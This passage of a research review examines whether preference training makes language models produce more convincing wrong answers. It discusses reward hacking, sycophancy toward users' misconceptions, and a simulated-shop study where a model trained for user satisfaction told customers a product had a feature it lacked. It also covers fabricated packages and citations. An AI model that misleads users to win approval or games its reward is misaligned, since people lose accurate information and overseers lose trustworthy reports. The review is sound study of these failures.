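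The ablation also doesn't show whether wrong answers became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues looked for *reward hacking*, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy. But wrong answers can become more persuasive while accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported. Testing for this requires human raters, and the rerun had none.

The rerun covered one of the three setups. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, since its reward model also lacked the passage, but they did not retest it or retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

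### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied that the flawed reward was part of the design, because a reward model without the passage imitates people who don't have time to check a long text for every answer. They pointed to earlier research in which judges also lacked the full text. They also said that they had not prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, especially outside the richest laboratories.

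Chandna and colleagues had objected that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. They also noted that the paper did not mention the shortened passages.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model, though the reward model is an extreme case because it cannot see the passage, and even a rater with three minutes could search the passage for a quotation. The reply is less convincing about the model's own input. Hurried raters are no reason to withhold the text from the model, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to provide it. Comparable situations do arise in practice, for example when someone asks a model without search for references it has not learned.

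### What survives

In the earlier calculation for a hard task, hidden errors became more frequent when the starting model gave few correct answers and raters approved most of the hidden errors. The reading task differed in that a guess between two answers is right half the time. But training could not favour the correct guesses, because the reward model had no passage to check them against.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and half of the arguments are convincing for both correct and incorrect answers. The reward is 0.8 for a convincing argument and 0.25 for an unconvincing one, whether or not the answer is correct. With β at 0.25, as before, an answer with a convincing argument has nine times the weight of an answer with an unconvincing one.

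| Kind of answer | Before training, % | After training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 25 | 45 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong but convincing | 25 | 45 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 25 | 5 |

Accuracy stays at 50% while convincing errors rise from 25% to 45% of answers. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern, so their reading-comprehension result is believable for a model that lacks the information it needs and a reward that is the same for correct answers and convincing errors. This match doesn't show that preference training usually has this effect, and their 24.1-point increase shouldn't be taken as an estimate for commercial models.

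The corrected version removed both conditions, and wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total. Hidden errors probably became less frequent too. For them to increase, raters would have had to accept more than 85% of the wrong answers at the end, assuming they accepted 46.7% at the start, as in the original study. A smaller rise in the acceptance rate would still mean that a larger share of the remaining errors was hidden, but nobody has measured that.

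The programming result is better supported, because the model received most of the problem descriptions in full and its reward resembled the tests that raters wrote. A program that handles only simple inputs can earn that reward, and the raters' own tests would often miss its faults. But the result comes from one small model and ten raters, and it still needs to be replicated without the length limits.

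### What raters and reward models prefer

Other studies measure whether people and reward models prefer wrong answers. In an early example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote responses to a user who believed each one. Some responses agreed with the user, and for these the researchers selected the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Others corrected the user, with or without an explanation.

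The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive wrong response higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the wrong response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the wrong response higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also chose the explained correction less often as the misconceptions got harder.

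Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to choose the best of many responses from a model instructed to agree with users. This reduced agreement with misconceptions overall, but on the hardest ones about 75% of the chosen responses still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge of truth had chosen them. Some kinds of undue agreement increased during Claude 2's preference training, although the model had already shown such behaviour before then.

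Later work suggests that ordinary preference data contains a weaker bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

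Much of that preference for agreeable answers was harmless because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against them in Community Alignment. The bias therefore depends on who is judging and the instructions they receive. Agreement is also only one way to make a wrong answer appealing, and it has little to do with a wrong standard deviation or an invented reference.

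Confidence may matter more for such errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a model on such scores rewards it for dropping the warning that could have prompted a reader to check.

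Fein and colleagues also tested what happened when a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly. The models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Attempts to correct one bias had sometimes created another. The developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove a preference for long answers, but these models could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

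Some of these biases can be repaired easily. Fein and colleagues identified the pattern of internal activity associated with hedging and removed it from the reward models' calculations. This reduced the penalty for uncertainty, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same technique failed for the bias towards agreeing with users, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right. The researchers did not train language models on the biased scores, so their results show the reward models' biases but not how strongly a language model would learn them.

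### Training for user satisfaction

Feedback from users can be a worse guide than feedback from hired raters, because users may judge an answer before they find out whether it was true. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this in a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). A customer who could see only the prices asked an assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature, ruled it out, or did not settle the question.

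The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant told the customer.

| Assistant's information | Told the customer the feature was present, before → after, % |
|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 → 97.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9 → 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 → 67.9 |

With the three situations weighted equally, the share of statements that matched the assistant's information fell from about 71% to 44%. The share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. This is the case where accuracy falls because the reward favours some wrong answers over correct ones.

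The hard-task condition can't fully explain this result. Before training, the model correctly described a missing feature as missing 61.9% of the time, so honest answers were common enough to reinforce. Training reduced that figure to 25.8%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs changed much less than its statements did, which suggests the model had not simply become confused about the products.

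Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback can produce misleading models, and say this has happened in commercial systems. But they question how much Wen and colleagues' experiment shows about ordinary training with hired raters. The simulated shop experiment doesn't settle this either, because its customers could not check the claims and the training rewarded their immediate reaction.

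### Packages, references and proofs before and after training

A direct test would count one kind of error in a model before and after preference training based on human approval, with no other training in between. No such test seems to exist for invented packages, invented references or errors in prose proofs. The available comparisons either combine several kinds of training or use a reward other than human approval.

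*Importing Phantoms* (2025) reports how often two models from the same family invented packages. Llama 3.1 70B invented at least one in 25.93% of its Python answers and 24.40% of its JavaScript answers, compared with 4.84% and 0.22% for Nemotron-Llama-3.1. Further training evidently need not make this error more common, but the comparison doesn't isolate preference training from other differences between the models. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports the effect of *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates chosen examples, using code free of invented packages. Two coding models still invented packages at rates of 2.66% and 10.27% after this training, which involved no human preferences.

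The nearest result for proofs comes from *Sequent-Prover* (2026), where adding direct preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points in a 27-billion-parameter model. The paper concerns formal reasoning that a program can check, so the result reveals little about proofs that people approve by reading.

The most relevant comparison is for references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Some questions concerned well-known works, others concerned obscure ones, and some had no correct reference. Models that had only been pretrained fabricated references at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for those with further training.

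Much of this rise could come from models learning to follow instructions. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained ones. A model that has learned to supply whatever users ask for will attempt more references, and some will be false. The further training also included supervised fine-tuning and other methods, so the overall rise can't be attributed to human preferences.

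Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the temptation to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Another test gave some support to the idea that rewards could encourage fabrication. A simple preference model that used only the surface features of citations, not whether the works existed, scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Naboulsi's conclusion was "possibly, but not proven". The study's language-model judge sometimes failed to confirm real works, which would make some of the fabrication rates too high.

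Studies of general factual questions have found mixed results. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their further-trained versions on 22,267 questions. After further training, the models assigned a probability of at least 95% to a wrong answer 10 to 35 times as often, and their accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers asked again, the further-trained models repeated the same false answer in about two thirds of these cases. A high probability inside the model doesn't make an answer more persuasive to a reader, but it lets errors pass automatic filters that look for low confidence.

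Part of that effect comes from preference training itself. When Huang and colleagues limited how strongly direct preference optimisation could separate preferred answers from rejected ones, confident errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with the standard method. But *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations in instruction-tuned models than in their pretrained versions on two benchmarks, one covering common misconceptions and the other covering conversations based on supplied text. The two studies used different questions and measures of error.

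The content of the preference data can matter more than whether a developer uses preference training. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) labelled each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer was less factual than the rejected one, they swapped the two before training, and they gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual. Across seven models, this method led to fewer hallucinations than either the starting models or standard preference training. In Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%.
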